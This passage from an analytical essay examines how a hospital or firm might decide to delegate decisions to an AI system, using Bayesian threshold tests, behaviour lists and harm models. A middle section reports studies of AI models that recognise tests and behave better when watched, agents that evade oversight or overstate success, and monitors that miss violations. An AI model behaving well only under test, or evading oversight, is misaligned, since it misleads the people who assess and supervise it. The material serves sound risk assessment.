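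The splicing explains why the alignment has to be nearly perfect. If the pharmacy system puts slightly more weight on speed than the hospital does, there is some order that the system would release but the chief pharmacist, knowing everything about how the system decides, would hold for a blood test. We can then construct a decision in which holding and releasing lead to different results only if the system has exactly this make-up. Delegating that decision can only hurt her. Since "every decision" includes this one, a single disagreement, however small, rules out universal delegation.

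In the proof, both parties maximize expected utility. Herrmann and colleagues accept that neural networks may not do this. They also argue that opaque systems make the problem harder, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the theorem.

### Delegating one kind of task

A hospital doesn't need to delegate every conceivable decision, and the requirements for delegation loosen quickly as the scope narrows. In another of the paper's examples, the principal will be offered a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. She thinks rain is 50% likely. The agent's probability is either 0.6 or 0.4, and she considers it so underconfident that learning it was 0.6 would make her sure of rain, and learning it was 0.4 would make her sure of a dry day. Letting the agent decide is at least as good as deciding now, whatever the price. At a price of 0.5, the agent buys exactly when,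 in her view, it will rain. At 0.9, the agent never buys, and she wouldn't either on her current beliefs. If she has to commit before learning the agent's probability, she should still delegate, even though learning that it was 0.6 would make her want the ticket at 0.9 and disagree with the agent's refusal.

Dorst and colleagues report that willingness to delegate all decisions about a question implies total trust on that question, but they only conjecture the converse.

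A difference in values can be harmless too. Herrmann and colleagues imagine a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Alice can open it and take the contents, or leave it closed and get 0. Opening is worth 2 on average, so on her own she would open it. Bob can see one amount that is not in the box, but he values opening at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal probability. Over the twelve equally likely cases, his choices earn her 1.92 on average, which is less than 2, so she should decide herself. If his bias were smaller than 1 in either direction, he would make the same choices as an unbiased Bob and earn her 2.33. Misalignment reduces what Alice earns only when it changes a choice, and there are fewer choices for it to change in a narrow task.

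Reach can outweigh the other factors. In another example, Alice and Bob agree on everything, but she has access to three boxes and he has access to those three plus two that always pay. The average payoff is 0.67 per box for her and 1.9 for him. Even if Bob charged a fee of 1 per box, which is a kind of misalignment, she would still gain by delegating. The paper's score also penalizes gains that someone passes up, so it can differ from a plain comparison of averages, but here both give the same result. Reach can also make delegation much worse if it gives the agent access to options that are worse than any the principal has. The hospital controls reach directly. A system that can only release or hold an order has fewer ways to do damage than one that can also change the dose.

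Delegating part of a task can be acceptable even when delegating all of it fails the threshold test. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) compares an AI system to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres, where longer spans are more dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. A walker who tolerates an average of up to 6 metres should not cross if she can't see the supports, even though the unweighted average is within her limit. If she can see them, she can use the short spans and avoid the long ones.

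Suppose that 80% of the pharmacy's orders are routine repeats and 20% are chemotherapy orders, and that the system's expected failure rate is 0.0005 on repeats and 0.01 on chemotherapy orders. Its expected rate across all orders is then 0.0024, which is worse than the pharmacists' 0.002. If the pharmacists fail at 0.002 on both kinds, delegating only the repeats lowers the hospital's overall rate to 0.0008, provided the hospital sorts the orders correctly before delegating any.

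### The case for expected benefit

The strongest reason to compare expected benefits is that refusing to delegate also harms people. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarizes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves that compares early and late introduction of self-driving cars in the United States. In one scenario, cars 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and the cars save 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in all 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves ran, and in the near term in most of them.

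These projections are conditional, and no such cars had gone on sale by the end of 2020. Much of the advantage comes from assuming that cars improve faster the more they drive, which doesn't apply to a pharmacy system that the supplier never retrains. Kalra warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry, and thought the right standard was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND also disclosed that her husband was president of a self-driving company, and stated that he had no influence on the work. Regardless of the model, though, a threshold set without considering the alternative can lead to avoidable deaths, and a threshold test won't detect them.

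The comparison depends on which alternatives it includes, and "pharmacists working alone" may not be the best one. *Local Trust*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a weather forecaster whose probabilities you would rather bet on than your own. The essay points out that you can do better still by hearing her forecast and then deciding. When she says 75%, your own best estimate is 70%, because you know she is a little overconfident. Similarly, a pharmacist who sees the system's warnings may outperform both the system and an unaided colleague. If assisted pharmacists failed on only 1 order in 2,000, the system with 1,000 clean orders would lose the comparison on safety, and the argument for delegating to it would depend on the staff time it saves.

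### The case for a threshold

*Irreversible harm* is the most familiar argument for a fixed limit. If a failure can be put right, a hospital can delegate when the average outcome looks favourable, watch what happens and stop if the decision proves wrong. Herrmann and colleagues note that this kind of trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. But a death caused by a pharmacist's error is as permanent as one caused by the system's. Irreversibility favours a threshold mainly where delegating could cause harm on a different scale, such as one fault that repeats in every ward overnight, or where the hospital couldn't easily reverse the decision because it had laid off its pharmacists.

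*Consent* is a better argument, because expected total harm can fall while some people's risk rises. Suppose 10% of orders are for children. A system that fails at a rate of 0.009 on those orders and 0.0001 on the rest has an overall failure rate of about 0.001. If pharmacists fail at a rate of 0.002 in both groups, delegation halves the number of dangerous releases but makes the children's risk four and a half times as high. Neither the children nor their parents agreed to that exchange. Applying the limit to each group separately would prevent it. Britain's workplace safety regulator similarly sets a tighter limit for people who have a risk imposed on them.

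A fixed limit also makes it easier to hold someone accountable. After an accident, an investigator can check whether the chief pharmacist stated a limit and whether the evidence met it. An expected-benefit calculation relies on estimates of h, H and c, and a manager who wants the system can adjust all three in its favour. However, a manager who approves a system will answer for its failures, while nobody answers for the errors that continue if she refuses it. This explains why institutions like thresholds, but it isn't a reason for patients to like them.

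The last argument for the confidence rule is distrust of one's own estimates. The comparison after 1,000 orders depends on an average, which small doubts can change a lot. If we assign a 1% probability to the test orders being so unlike real ones that the system will fail on one real order in five, the expected failure rate rises from 0.0010 to 0.0030, and the comparison then favors the pharmacists. Posterior confidence falls only from 63.3% to 62.6%. Distrust is therefore a reason to demand a margin, but it doesn't show that the confidence rule is the right way to get one, because that rule barely responds to this kind of doubt.

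A defender of expected utility can reply that the threshold is unnecessary if the utilities include all these concerns, for example by counting harm to children more heavily and adding a penalty for irreversible outcomes. This works in principle, but nobody knows the right weights, and the person choosing them often has a stake in the answer. A threshold is cruder than a full set of weights, but other people can check it.

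### A constraint plus an objective

The two tests can do different jobs in one decision. The threshold becomes a constraint that any delegation has to satisfy, and expected benefit becomes the objective for choosing among the options that remain:

choose the option d with the highest E[U(d) | data], subject to P(p_d ≤ p* | data) ≥ c for every option that delegates,

where U(d) is the benefit of option d after subtracting its harms, p_d is the failure probability under it, and c is now the required confidence, as in the previous section. British safety regulation has the same structure, with an upper limit and a duty to reduce risk further below it.

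Here is the result for the three pharmacy systems, counting only dangerous releases in the objective:

| System | Confidence that p ≤ 0.001 | Posterior mean of p | Meets the constraint | Safer on average than pharmacists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 3,000 clean orders | 95.0% | 0.00033 | Yes | Yes |
| Original, stopped at 1,000 clean orders | 63.3% | 0.0010 | No | Yes |
| Rival, 50 clean orders | 96.0% | 0.0021 | Yes | No |

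Only the system with 3,000 clean orders gets the task. The hospital could deal with the consent problem by adding a separate constraint for each group of patients.

The constraint doesn't apply to keeping the pharmacists, who would fail it themselves at 0.002. The hospital has to do something with its orders, so one option must always be open. But this exemption makes the combined rule stricter on machines than on people, and the hospital should be able to justify that with a better reason than habit, such as leaving a margin for error in its own estimates.

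The constraint can also lead to more dangerous releases, and the chief pharmacist can calculate the expected number. The system that stopped at 1,000 orders needs another 1,994 clean ones to pass. If her staff can check test results at the full rate of 2,000 orders a day, that takes a day and adds about two expected dangerous releases. If they can check only 50 a day, it takes 40 days and adds about 80. The extra orders have only a 33% chance of all being clean. Two extra releases are acceptable for the added assurance, but 80 may not be. If they aren't, she has grounds to set a different limit for the next system before its test begins.

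## Listing the behaviours the system might have

The earlier calculations assumed that the pharmacy system fails at the same rate in tests as on real orders. If something about the tests makes it behave better, it can complete 3,000 test orders without a failure and still send dangerous orders to the wards, yet the formula will still give a posterior confidence of 95.0%. To allow for such behaviour, the assessor has to list the possibilities before calculating anything.

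The *behaviour set* lists every way the system could behave under the model. Each behaviour assigns a failure probability to each set of conditions. The assessor uses a behaviour's failure probability in tests to update on the test record, and its failure probability in use to reach a verdict.

### Building the list

The simplest behaviour is a constant failure rate. A uniform prior covers every constant rate p from 0 to 1, but it leaves out every behaviour whose rate varies.

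Rates often vary with context. Suppose only 100 of the 3,000 clean test orders came from night shifts. If the chief pharmacist assumes the rate is constant, all 3,000 orders are evidence about nights, and her confidence that the night rate is within the threshold is 95.0%. If she instead gives the night rate its own uniform prior, independent of the day rate, only the 100 night orders are evidence about it, and her confidence drops to 9.6%. A sensible answer probably lies between these, since a system that works by day usually works about as well by night. To calculate it, she has to state how closely she thinks the two rates are linked.

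Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment at the AI developer Anthropic, in which researchers trained a version of the company's model Claude on flawed tasks that taught it to cheat. The resulting model behaved no worse than the ordinary one on requests unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible, they could get it to do things it had otherwise refused, so an average over the two contexts would not accurately describe its behaviour in either.

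Some failures happen only on particular inputs. For example, a software fault might make the pharmacy system fail on every order dated 29 February and on 1 in 10,000 other orders. Averaged over four years, its failure rate would be about 0.0008, which is within the threshold, but it would cause 2,000 dangerous releases in one day. A test in June can't reveal the 29 February failures. Random sampling works well for inputs that turn up at a steady rate, because the test then contains them as often as real use does. It does little to detect failures triggered by a date, a new drug, or a person who has learned which input causes the failure.

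The last possibility is that the system behaves differently in tests than in use. Test orders may be tidier than real ones, or an AI model may detect a test and respond differently.

The assessor doesn't need to list every possible cause. Two faults with the same failure rates in tests and in use lead to the same verdict, so she can treat them as one behaviour. She should separate them if they differ in what a test would show or in which side of the threshold they fall on. (Correlated trials and changed software versions also break the simple model, and the section on gathering test evidence deals with them.)

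### Why an omitted behaviour cannot recover

Bayes' theorem multiplies each behaviour's prior by its likelihood, so a behaviour with a prior of zero has a posterior of zero whatever the data. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states this as a formal condition on Bayesian updating.

A tiny prior is very different from a zero prior. Suppose the chief pharmacist thinks a failure rate of 1 in 100 is a million times less probable than a rate of 1 in 10,000. Each failure is 100 times as probable under the higher rate, so three failures in a row would make the two rates equally probable. If she had left the higher rate off the list, its prior would be zero, and no number of failures could raise its probability.

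Once a behaviour is listed, its probability rises only if the evidence is more probable under that behaviour than under the alternatives.

### Three behaviours for the pharmacy

Suppose the chief pharmacist replaces the uniform prior with a list of three behaviours. A *sound* system fails on 1 order in 10,000, both in tests and in use. A *poor* system fails on 1 in 100 in both. A *test-only* system fails as rarely as the sound one in tests, but on 1 order in 100 in use. The behaviours and the priors below are invented for illustration. The table shows the result of 3,000 test orders without a failure.

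| Behaviour | Failure rate in tests | Failure rate in use | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.70 | 0.741 | 93.3% |
| Poor | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 8 × 10^-14 | practically 0 |
| Test-only | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.741 | 6.7% |

Only the sound behaviour meets the threshold in use, so posterior confidence is 93.3% and the system fails the hospital's 95% rule. If the list had left out the test-only behaviour, the same record would have given almost 100% confidence.

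Confidence starts at 70%, reaches 91.8% after 300 clean orders and 93.3% after 1,000, and then stays there, so more tests of the same kind won't help. Almost all the gain comes from ruling out the poor behaviour. Any given test result is as likely under the sound behaviour as under the test-only behaviour, so their odds remain at 0.70 to 0.05, or 14 to 1, after any number of orders.

*Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) illustrates the same problem with swans. One hypothesis is that all swans are white, and another is that all swans are black except in Raleigh, where they are white. Counting white swans in Raleigh can never show which is true. The paper quotes Karl Popper's complaint that in such cases the prior ranking of the hypotheses is "unshakable by any favourable evidence".

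The odds needed to pass are easy to derive. Let s be the prior of the sound behaviour and d the prior of the test-only behaviour. Once the tests have eliminated the poor behaviour, posterior confidence is s/(s + d). This reaches the required confidence c when

s/d ≥ c/(1 − c).

For c = 95%, the break-even ratio is 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1. If the poor behaviour keeps its prior of 0.25, the other two share 0.75, so the test-only behaviour can have a prior of at most 0.0375. The verdict depends on whether the chief pharmacist sets that prior at 0.05 or 0.0375, a difference that few people could defend from memory or instinct. If she required 99% confidence, the break-even ratio would be 99 to 1.

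The system fails the confidence rule but passes the other decision rules. The posterior mean of its failure rate in use is 0.00076, below the threshold of 0.001 and well below the pharmacists' 0.002. An expected-benefit comparison would also favour delegation.

The test-only behaviour's being more complicated than the sound one is a weak reason to dismiss it, because simplicity depends on the language used to describe a hypothesis. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) gives the well-known example of "grue", which means green until 2020 and blue afterwards. "All emeralds are grue" is as short as "all emeralds are green". A better reason to give the test-only behaviour a low prior would be that the system has no means of producing it. A checker that applies fixed rules to each order can't behave differently because it is being tested, although it may still do worse on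 real orders if they differ from the test orders. This reason is much weaker for a system built on a large language model.

### What studies have found about AI models and tests

An AI model's ability to recognise that it is being tested is called *evaluation awareness*. This leads to test-only behaviour only if the model also acts differently because it has recognised a test, and most studies measure only recognition.

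The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 experiment by Needham and colleagues in which nine models judged whether each of 1,000 transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from a test or from real use. The researchers scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools. Two human reviewers scored 0.996 on the agent transcripts. All the models labelled too many transcripts as tests.

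Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) ran a similar exercise in *EvalDetectBench* with 12 models, including several newer ones. The team, which included researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute, used 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and each commercial developer's newest model scored highest in its family. The earlier study *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) had also found that larger models recognised tests better.

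Li and colleagues found that 11% of the variation in how test-like real transcripts looked was due to which model wrote them, so a benchmark can partly measure writing style. They also treat their scores as an upper limit, because a model that can't tell tests from real use when asked is unlikely to notice the difference unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested.

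A model may also distinguish tests from ordinary use internally without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) searched the internal activations of six openly available models for a direction that separated test prompts from ordinary conversations, and found one in every model, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test showed no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely correlated with what the model wrote. If a model rarely mentions being tested, that is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't noticed.

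There is less evidence on changed behaviour, and it is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six OpenAI models in a safety test with the same models in comparable real situations. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the test measured whether an agent respects warnings, and the real cases came from anonymized records of OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models wrote that they might be in a test during 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

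The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain the gap. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about ignoring malicious instructions planted in their material. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling the models only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the purpose had a substantial effect, raising the success rate if the stated purpose was right and lowering it if it was wrong. The size of the gap is uncertain because the study used six models and matched test cases to real ones only approximately.

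Other results show the pattern that would worry the hospital. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempts them to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's shortcut rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, went from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the post as very tentative, and the comparison covers a single, rather obvious trap.

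In *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, Fadelli reports a broader experiment on ten models. Researchers gave the models everyday dilemmas and a rule to follow, and hinted either that someone might monitor the answers or that nobody would. The difference in rule-following between the two conditions, averaged over 32 values such as sympathy and autonomy, ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points across the models.

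Developers have data on this effect that they haven't used to estimate its size. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic does little to estimate how far, or in which direction, those choices changed the model's behaviour. An assessor needs that estimate to set the failure rate of a test-only behaviour.

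None of these figures is a prior for the pharmacy system, but they make it hard to dismiss 5% as too suspicious for a system built on a recent language model. The OpenAI result also suggests adding a fourth behaviour to the list, poor in tests but sound in use. A clean test record rules this behaviour out, but a record with many failures does not, so a hospital that left it off the list might reject a good system.

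### Evidence that can separate the two behaviours

The sound and test-only behaviours differ only in use, so the most direct evidence comes from use. The hospital could let the system process real orders while a pharmacist still approves every release, as Utah's physicians did with prescriptions. Each clean order is 0.9999/0.99, or about 1.01, times as probable under the sound behaviour as under the test-only one. After 31 clean orders, the odds rise from 14 to 1 to just over 19 to 1, and the system passes; more test orders, even a million, could not have raised the odds enough. A single failure at odds of 14 to 1 would cut them to about 0.14 to 1, and posterior confidence to 12%.

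This works only if the system treats supervised orders like unsupervised ones. If its inputs show that a pharmacist will check the release, supervised use may be just another test. The hospital should hide the approval step from the system.

Failures in real use can be measured on a larger scale. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions with AI programming agents and found severe cases of evading oversight in about 2% of them, and of overstating success in a similar share. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out that monitors can miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take a long time to appear.

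A developer can also replay real work. OpenAI, for example, removes identifying details from users' conversations and has a new model continue from the same point. For agents, a second model simulates the software tools' replies, and inconsistencies in those replies can reveal to the agent that the tools are simulated.

The hospital could also submit otherwise identical orders with and without signs of a test, such as obviously invented patient names, and compare the failure rates. Equal rates would be evidence against the test-only behaviour, provided the system treated those signs as evidence of a test.

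Clean test results can be much more informative if there is evidence that the system recognises tests only some of the time. Suppose a test-only system recognises 90% of test orders, independently of one another, and fails at its real rate of 1 in 100 on the rest. Its failure rate in tests is then about 0.0011, and 3,000 clean orders raise posterior confidence to 99.6%. If it recognises 99% of them, confidence reaches only 94.96%, just short of passing. The calculation does not hold if all the test orders share a telltale feature, because the system may then recognise all of them or none.

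Reading what a model writes before it acts is less reliable. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model checked another's actions for violations. The checker missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full written reasoning. Deliberate searches for bad behaviour can reveal more. OpenAI gives auditing agents a large computing budget to vary tasks until a model misbehaves, and these agents have caught models using other people's credentials. Such a search can prove that a failure exists, but it doesn't measure how often it occurs, because the auditor chose difficult cases.

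### When the true behaviour is not on the list

Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, distinguish uncertainty about how to weigh the models on a list from *misspecification*, the possibility that the models themselves give flawed probabilities. The hospital's uncertainty about 5% or 3.75% was about weights. If the system's true failure rate isn't on the list, changing the weights won't fix the problem.

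If the list contains only the sound and poor behaviours, with their priors still in the ratio 0.70 to 0.25, a system whose true failure rate is 1 in 500, twice the threshold, can pass. Such a system would be expected to fail 6 times in 3,000 orders. A record of exactly 6 failures is 8.7 times as probable under the sound behaviour as under the poor one, so the posterior confidence is 96.0%, which is enough to pass. With a uniform prior over all constant rates, the same record would give a confidence of about 3%.

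The posterior measures only how probable the listed behaviours are relative to each other. The expected number of failures is 0.3 under the sound behaviour and 30 under the poor one. Six failures is a bad fit for both, but a worse fit for the poor one.

In general, the posterior settles on the listed behaviour closest to the truth in *relative entropy*, a measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts data from another. If the true failure rate is q and a listed behaviour has rate p, the relative entropy per order is

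D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is the average amount by which the true behaviour's log-likelihood exceeds the listed one's. It is zero if p = q and positive otherwise. Over n independent orders, the likelihood ratio between two listed behaviours grows roughly as e raised to n times the difference between their D values. For q = 0.002, D is 0.0041 for the sound behaviour and 0.0048 for the poor one. Over 3,000 orders, this small difference produces the factor of 8.7.

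A longer test makes the error worse. With 60 failures in 30,000 orders, the odds in favour of the sound behaviour exceed 6 billion to 1. With this list, the posterior eventually converges on the sound behaviour for any system with a true failure rate below about 1 in 464, even though any rate above 1 in 1,000 breaks the threshold.

A list that omits the system's true behaviour does no damage if the closest listed behaviour is on the same side of the threshold. Here the chief pharmacist could avoid the error by listing more rates, especially around 1 in 1,000, but she can't list a kind of behaviour that hasn't occurred to her. This also limits the safety bound discussed in the section on what happens after delegation, which requires the true theory to be in the set.

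### The catch-all hypothesis

The assessor could reserve some probability for whatever she hasn't thought of. The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested doing this with a *catch-all hypothesis*, which states that none of the listed hypotheses is true. It makes the list complete and keeps the listed behaviours from taking up all the probability.

To update the probability of the catch-all, however, the assessor needs its likelihood, which is the probability of 3,000 clean orders if the system behaves in some way that nobody has described. That probability depends on how the system behaves, which the catch-all doesn't specify. John Earman, another philosopher, regarded this as a serious difficulty for Bayesian accounts of science.

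In the pharmacy example, we can replace the test-only behaviour with a catch-all that has the same prior of 0.05 and counts as unacceptable. Posterior confidence is then almost 100% if the clean record is impossible under the catch-all, but 91.2% if the record is certain under it. Whether the hospital passes the system therefore depends on the probability of a clean record under the catch-all, which nobody can supply.

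In the worst case, more clean orders lower confidence. It falls to 41% after 30,000 clean orders, because a sound system should have failed about three times by then, while the catch-all predicted no failures. Confidence would fall less if the sound behaviours included lower failure rates.

One reply is to describe the catch-all by a set of probability assignments instead of a single number, as Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015) do in *New theory about old evidence*. They call their framework *open-minded Bayesianism*. When someone proposes a new hypothesis, the assessor splits the catch-all into that hypothesis and a smaller catch-all, and keeps the ratios among the old hypotheses. For example, if a pharmacist thought of the test-only behaviour halfway through the project, the hospital could give it 0.04 of the catch-all's 0.05, leaving 0.01. The ratio of the sound behaviour's probability to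 the poor behaviour's would stay at 0.70 to 0.25.

Earman had already noticed that each new theory takes probability from the catch-all and leaves less for the next, so a correct theory that arrives late may start with very little. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) describes another problem. An ordinary Bayesian whose list includes the truth will, given enough data, come to predict as well as someone who knows it. Wenmackers and Romeijn's version loses this guarantee because people can keep proposing false hypotheses tailored to the existing data. The paper restores a form of the guarantee by not counting a new hypothesis's fit to old results in its favour. A hospital could likewise judge any newly suggested behaviour only on orders processed after the suggestion.

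Another option is to replace the catch-all with a more definite hypothesis. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) tests physicists' favoured theories against extra hypotheses of the form "some other viable theory explains this piece of evidence". For the pharmacy, the equivalent would be "something other than soundness explains the clean record". Its likelihood can be defined to match that of the sound behaviour, in which case a prior of 5% for this hypothesis gives 93.3% again. The assessor now has a likelihood, but her prior determines the verdict.

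*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) starts with a class of hypotheses large enough to contain every reasonable one, so no catch-all is needed. Each hypothesis gets a prior of 2^−K, where K is the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. But no general procedure can calculate K. The class also includes the hypothesis that the system behaves soundly only during tests, and clean test results can't distinguish this from the hypothesis that it always does.

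Kyle Stanford's argument from *unconceived alternatives* is a reason to give the catch-all a substantial prior. He observed that scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of, and that later generations then accepted another that fitted the earlier evidence equally well. Scientists today are therefore probably missing alternatives too. The argument seems strongest for fundamental theories, where the range of possible explanations is vast. With a system that can only release or hold an order, there are fewer possible behaviours to overlook.

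The hospital can reduce the problem further by listing outcomes instead of causes. The system's failure rate in tests is either within the threshold or above it, and its average failure rate over the period of use is also either within or above it. This gives four combinations, which cover every possible behaviour. Unconceived causes are still a problem because the chief pharmacist may give too little probability to "within the threshold in tests, above it in use" if she can't imagine how it would come about. But she now has to give that combination an explicit probability, which colleagues can challenge.

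If she is unwilling to do even that, she can still report the odds between the behaviours she has listed. *Thou shalt not take sides* (2015) notes that Bayesian methods yield real probabilities only when all the possible explanations are included, and otherwise give only odds ratios. "Sound is 14 times as probable as test-only" can be true whatever is missing from the list, but the hospital can't apply the 95% rule to those odds alone, because the rule requires a probability.

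### Predictive checks

The assessor can often discover that her list is missing a behaviour without knowing which one. In a *predictive check*, she calculates how probable a result at least as extreme as the observed one would be under each behaviour on the list. If it is very improbable under all of them, she should distrust the list, even if the posterior strongly favours one behaviour.

The system with six failures in 3,000 orders fails this check. A sound system would produce six or more failures about once in 1.3 million such tests, and a poor one would produce six or fewer about once in 9 million. The 96.0% confidence came from comparing only these two explanations, both of which fit the data very poorly.

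The chief pharmacist should check more than the total number of failures. If chemotherapy makes up 20% of orders and the failure rate is the same for every kind of order, the chance that all six failures involve chemotherapy is 0.2^6, or 1 in 15,625. Such a cluster would be a reason to replace the single rate with separate rates for different kinds of order. She should choose most of these checks in advance, since anyone who looks at enough features of a record will find an unusual one.

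A predictive check on the test record can't expose the test-only behaviour, because a system with that behaviour would also be expected to process the 3,000 test orders without a failure. The hospital would have to extend the check to supervised use. Among 1,000 real orders, a sound system should fail about 0.1 times on average and a test-only one about 10 times. Suppose the hospital sees three failures. A sound system would fail three or more times in about one in 6,500 such trials, and a test-only one would fail three or fewer times in about one in 100. The better conclusion is that the real failure rate lies between the two, although Bayes' theorem would now favour the test-only behaviour. The chief pharmacist should add the missing rates to the list and test the longer list on new orders, because she used the three failures to write it.

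## Modelling the path from conditions and behaviour to harm

Delegation can increase harm even if the system makes no more mistakes than before. While pharmacists approve every release, a tenfold overdose has to get past both a pharmacist and a nurse to reach a patient. After delegation, only the nurse can stop it. An organization that sets its limit on harm, rather than on dangerous releases as the hospital did, has to model how often a failure gets past the remaining checks.

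### Three factors of expected loss

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, split the expected loss from one decision into three factors:

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H].

Here F is a failure, H is harm, S is the severity of the harm and A is the level of automation, from 0 to 1. The middle factor is the probability that a failure leads to harm at automation level A. Delegation raises this probability by removing a check.

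Their stylized example is a lender that handles 1,000 credit applications a month. The model fails on 3% of them, and each harmful decision costs $50,000. If 85% of failures go through without anyone intervening, the expected loss is 1,000 × 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000, or $1,275,000 a month. If human reviewers catch 85% of failures, the expected loss from the same model falls to $225,000 a month.

The proof is short. If there is no loss without harm, expected loss is P(H) × E[S | H]. The probability of harm has two parts, harm after a failure and harm without one:

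P(H) = P(F) × P(H | F, A) + P(no F) × P(H | no F, A).

Srivastava and Sah assume that the second part is zero and that P(F) doesn't change with A, which leaves the three factors. The first assumption excludes cases such as an unforeseen allergic reaction to a correctly released drug.

They also prove that the middle factor equals the probability that a failed output is carried out, provided that harm occurs whenever a failed output is carried out and only then. An organization can measure this probability more easily than harm, for example by recording how quickly staff detect a failure and override it. If only some of the failed outputs that are carried out cause harm, the measured probability is an upper limit on the middle factor.

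Nobody has tested the assumptions on real deployments. Srivastava and Sah leave open how the middle factor rises with automation, whether P(F) stays the same, and whether severity changes. They estimate that a credible study would need more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from lightly automated systems. The assumption that severity stays the same looks especially doubtful, since an unsupervised system can repeat a failure many times before anyone notices.

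Their one real case is the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software deployment. They use that loss as the expected loss in the equation, set the middle factor to 0.9 and severity to $500 million, and get a failure probability of 0.98. But $440 million was the loss from a single failure, not an average over many deployments. A firm whose deployments fail once in a hundred times could have lost the same amount, so the 0.98 is very little help in estimating Knight Capital's actual failure rate.

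The paper also concludes that highly automated organizations should move money from improving models to improving oversight. Halving any one factor in the formula halves the loss, so the formula gives no reason to prefer either. The advice holds where oversight is cheaper to improve, which is plausible for a firm that has hardly any oversight.

### How a Bayesian network works

A single P(F) averages over all conditions, which is a problem if the same fog that makes a vehicle err also makes the error harder to stop. A *Bayesian network* represents the conditions separately. It is a diagram whose nodes are variables, such as visibility, the system's behaviour, whether a check works and whether harm occurs. An arrow from one node to another means the second node's probabilities depend on the first node's value. The arrows never form a loop.

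Each node has a probability table, with one row for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. To get the probability of one complete case, such as "poor visibility, error, not stopped, harm", the assessor multiplies one entry from each table. The probability of harm is the sum of the probabilities of all the cases that end in harm.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl formalized Bayesian networks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that they can represent a chain of events in which each stage depends on the one before, while simpler risk models often treat the stages as independent.

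### An invented site vehicle

Suppose a construction company wants a driverless vehicle to carry materials around a site without a supervisor watching each trip. Harm means a collision that causes damage or injury, and the site manager will accept at most a 0.001 probability of harm per task. All the figures are invented.

Visibility is clear on 90% of tasks and poor on 10%. The vehicle makes an error that could cause a collision on 0.001 of clear tasks and 0.02 of poor ones. With a supervisor watching, 90% of errors are stopped in time. Automatic safeguards alone stop 30%. The network has an arrow from visibility to error, one from the mode of operation (supervised or delegated) to whether an error is stopped, and arrows from both of these to harm. The calculation is

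P(harm | mode) = Σ P(visibility) × P(error | visibility) × P(not stopped | mode),

where the sum runs over clear and poor visibility.

| Visibility | Share of tasks | Error rate | Contribution to harm, supervised | Contribution to harm, delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 0.001 | 0.00009 | 0.00063 |
| Poor | 10% | 0.02 | 0.00020 | 0.00140 |
| All tasks | 100% | 0.0029 | 0.00029 | 0.00203 |

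Delegation makes harm seven times as probable, although the vehicle drives no worse. Full delegation fails the test at about twice the limit. (This applies the mean rule, because the network gives an average probability of harm.)

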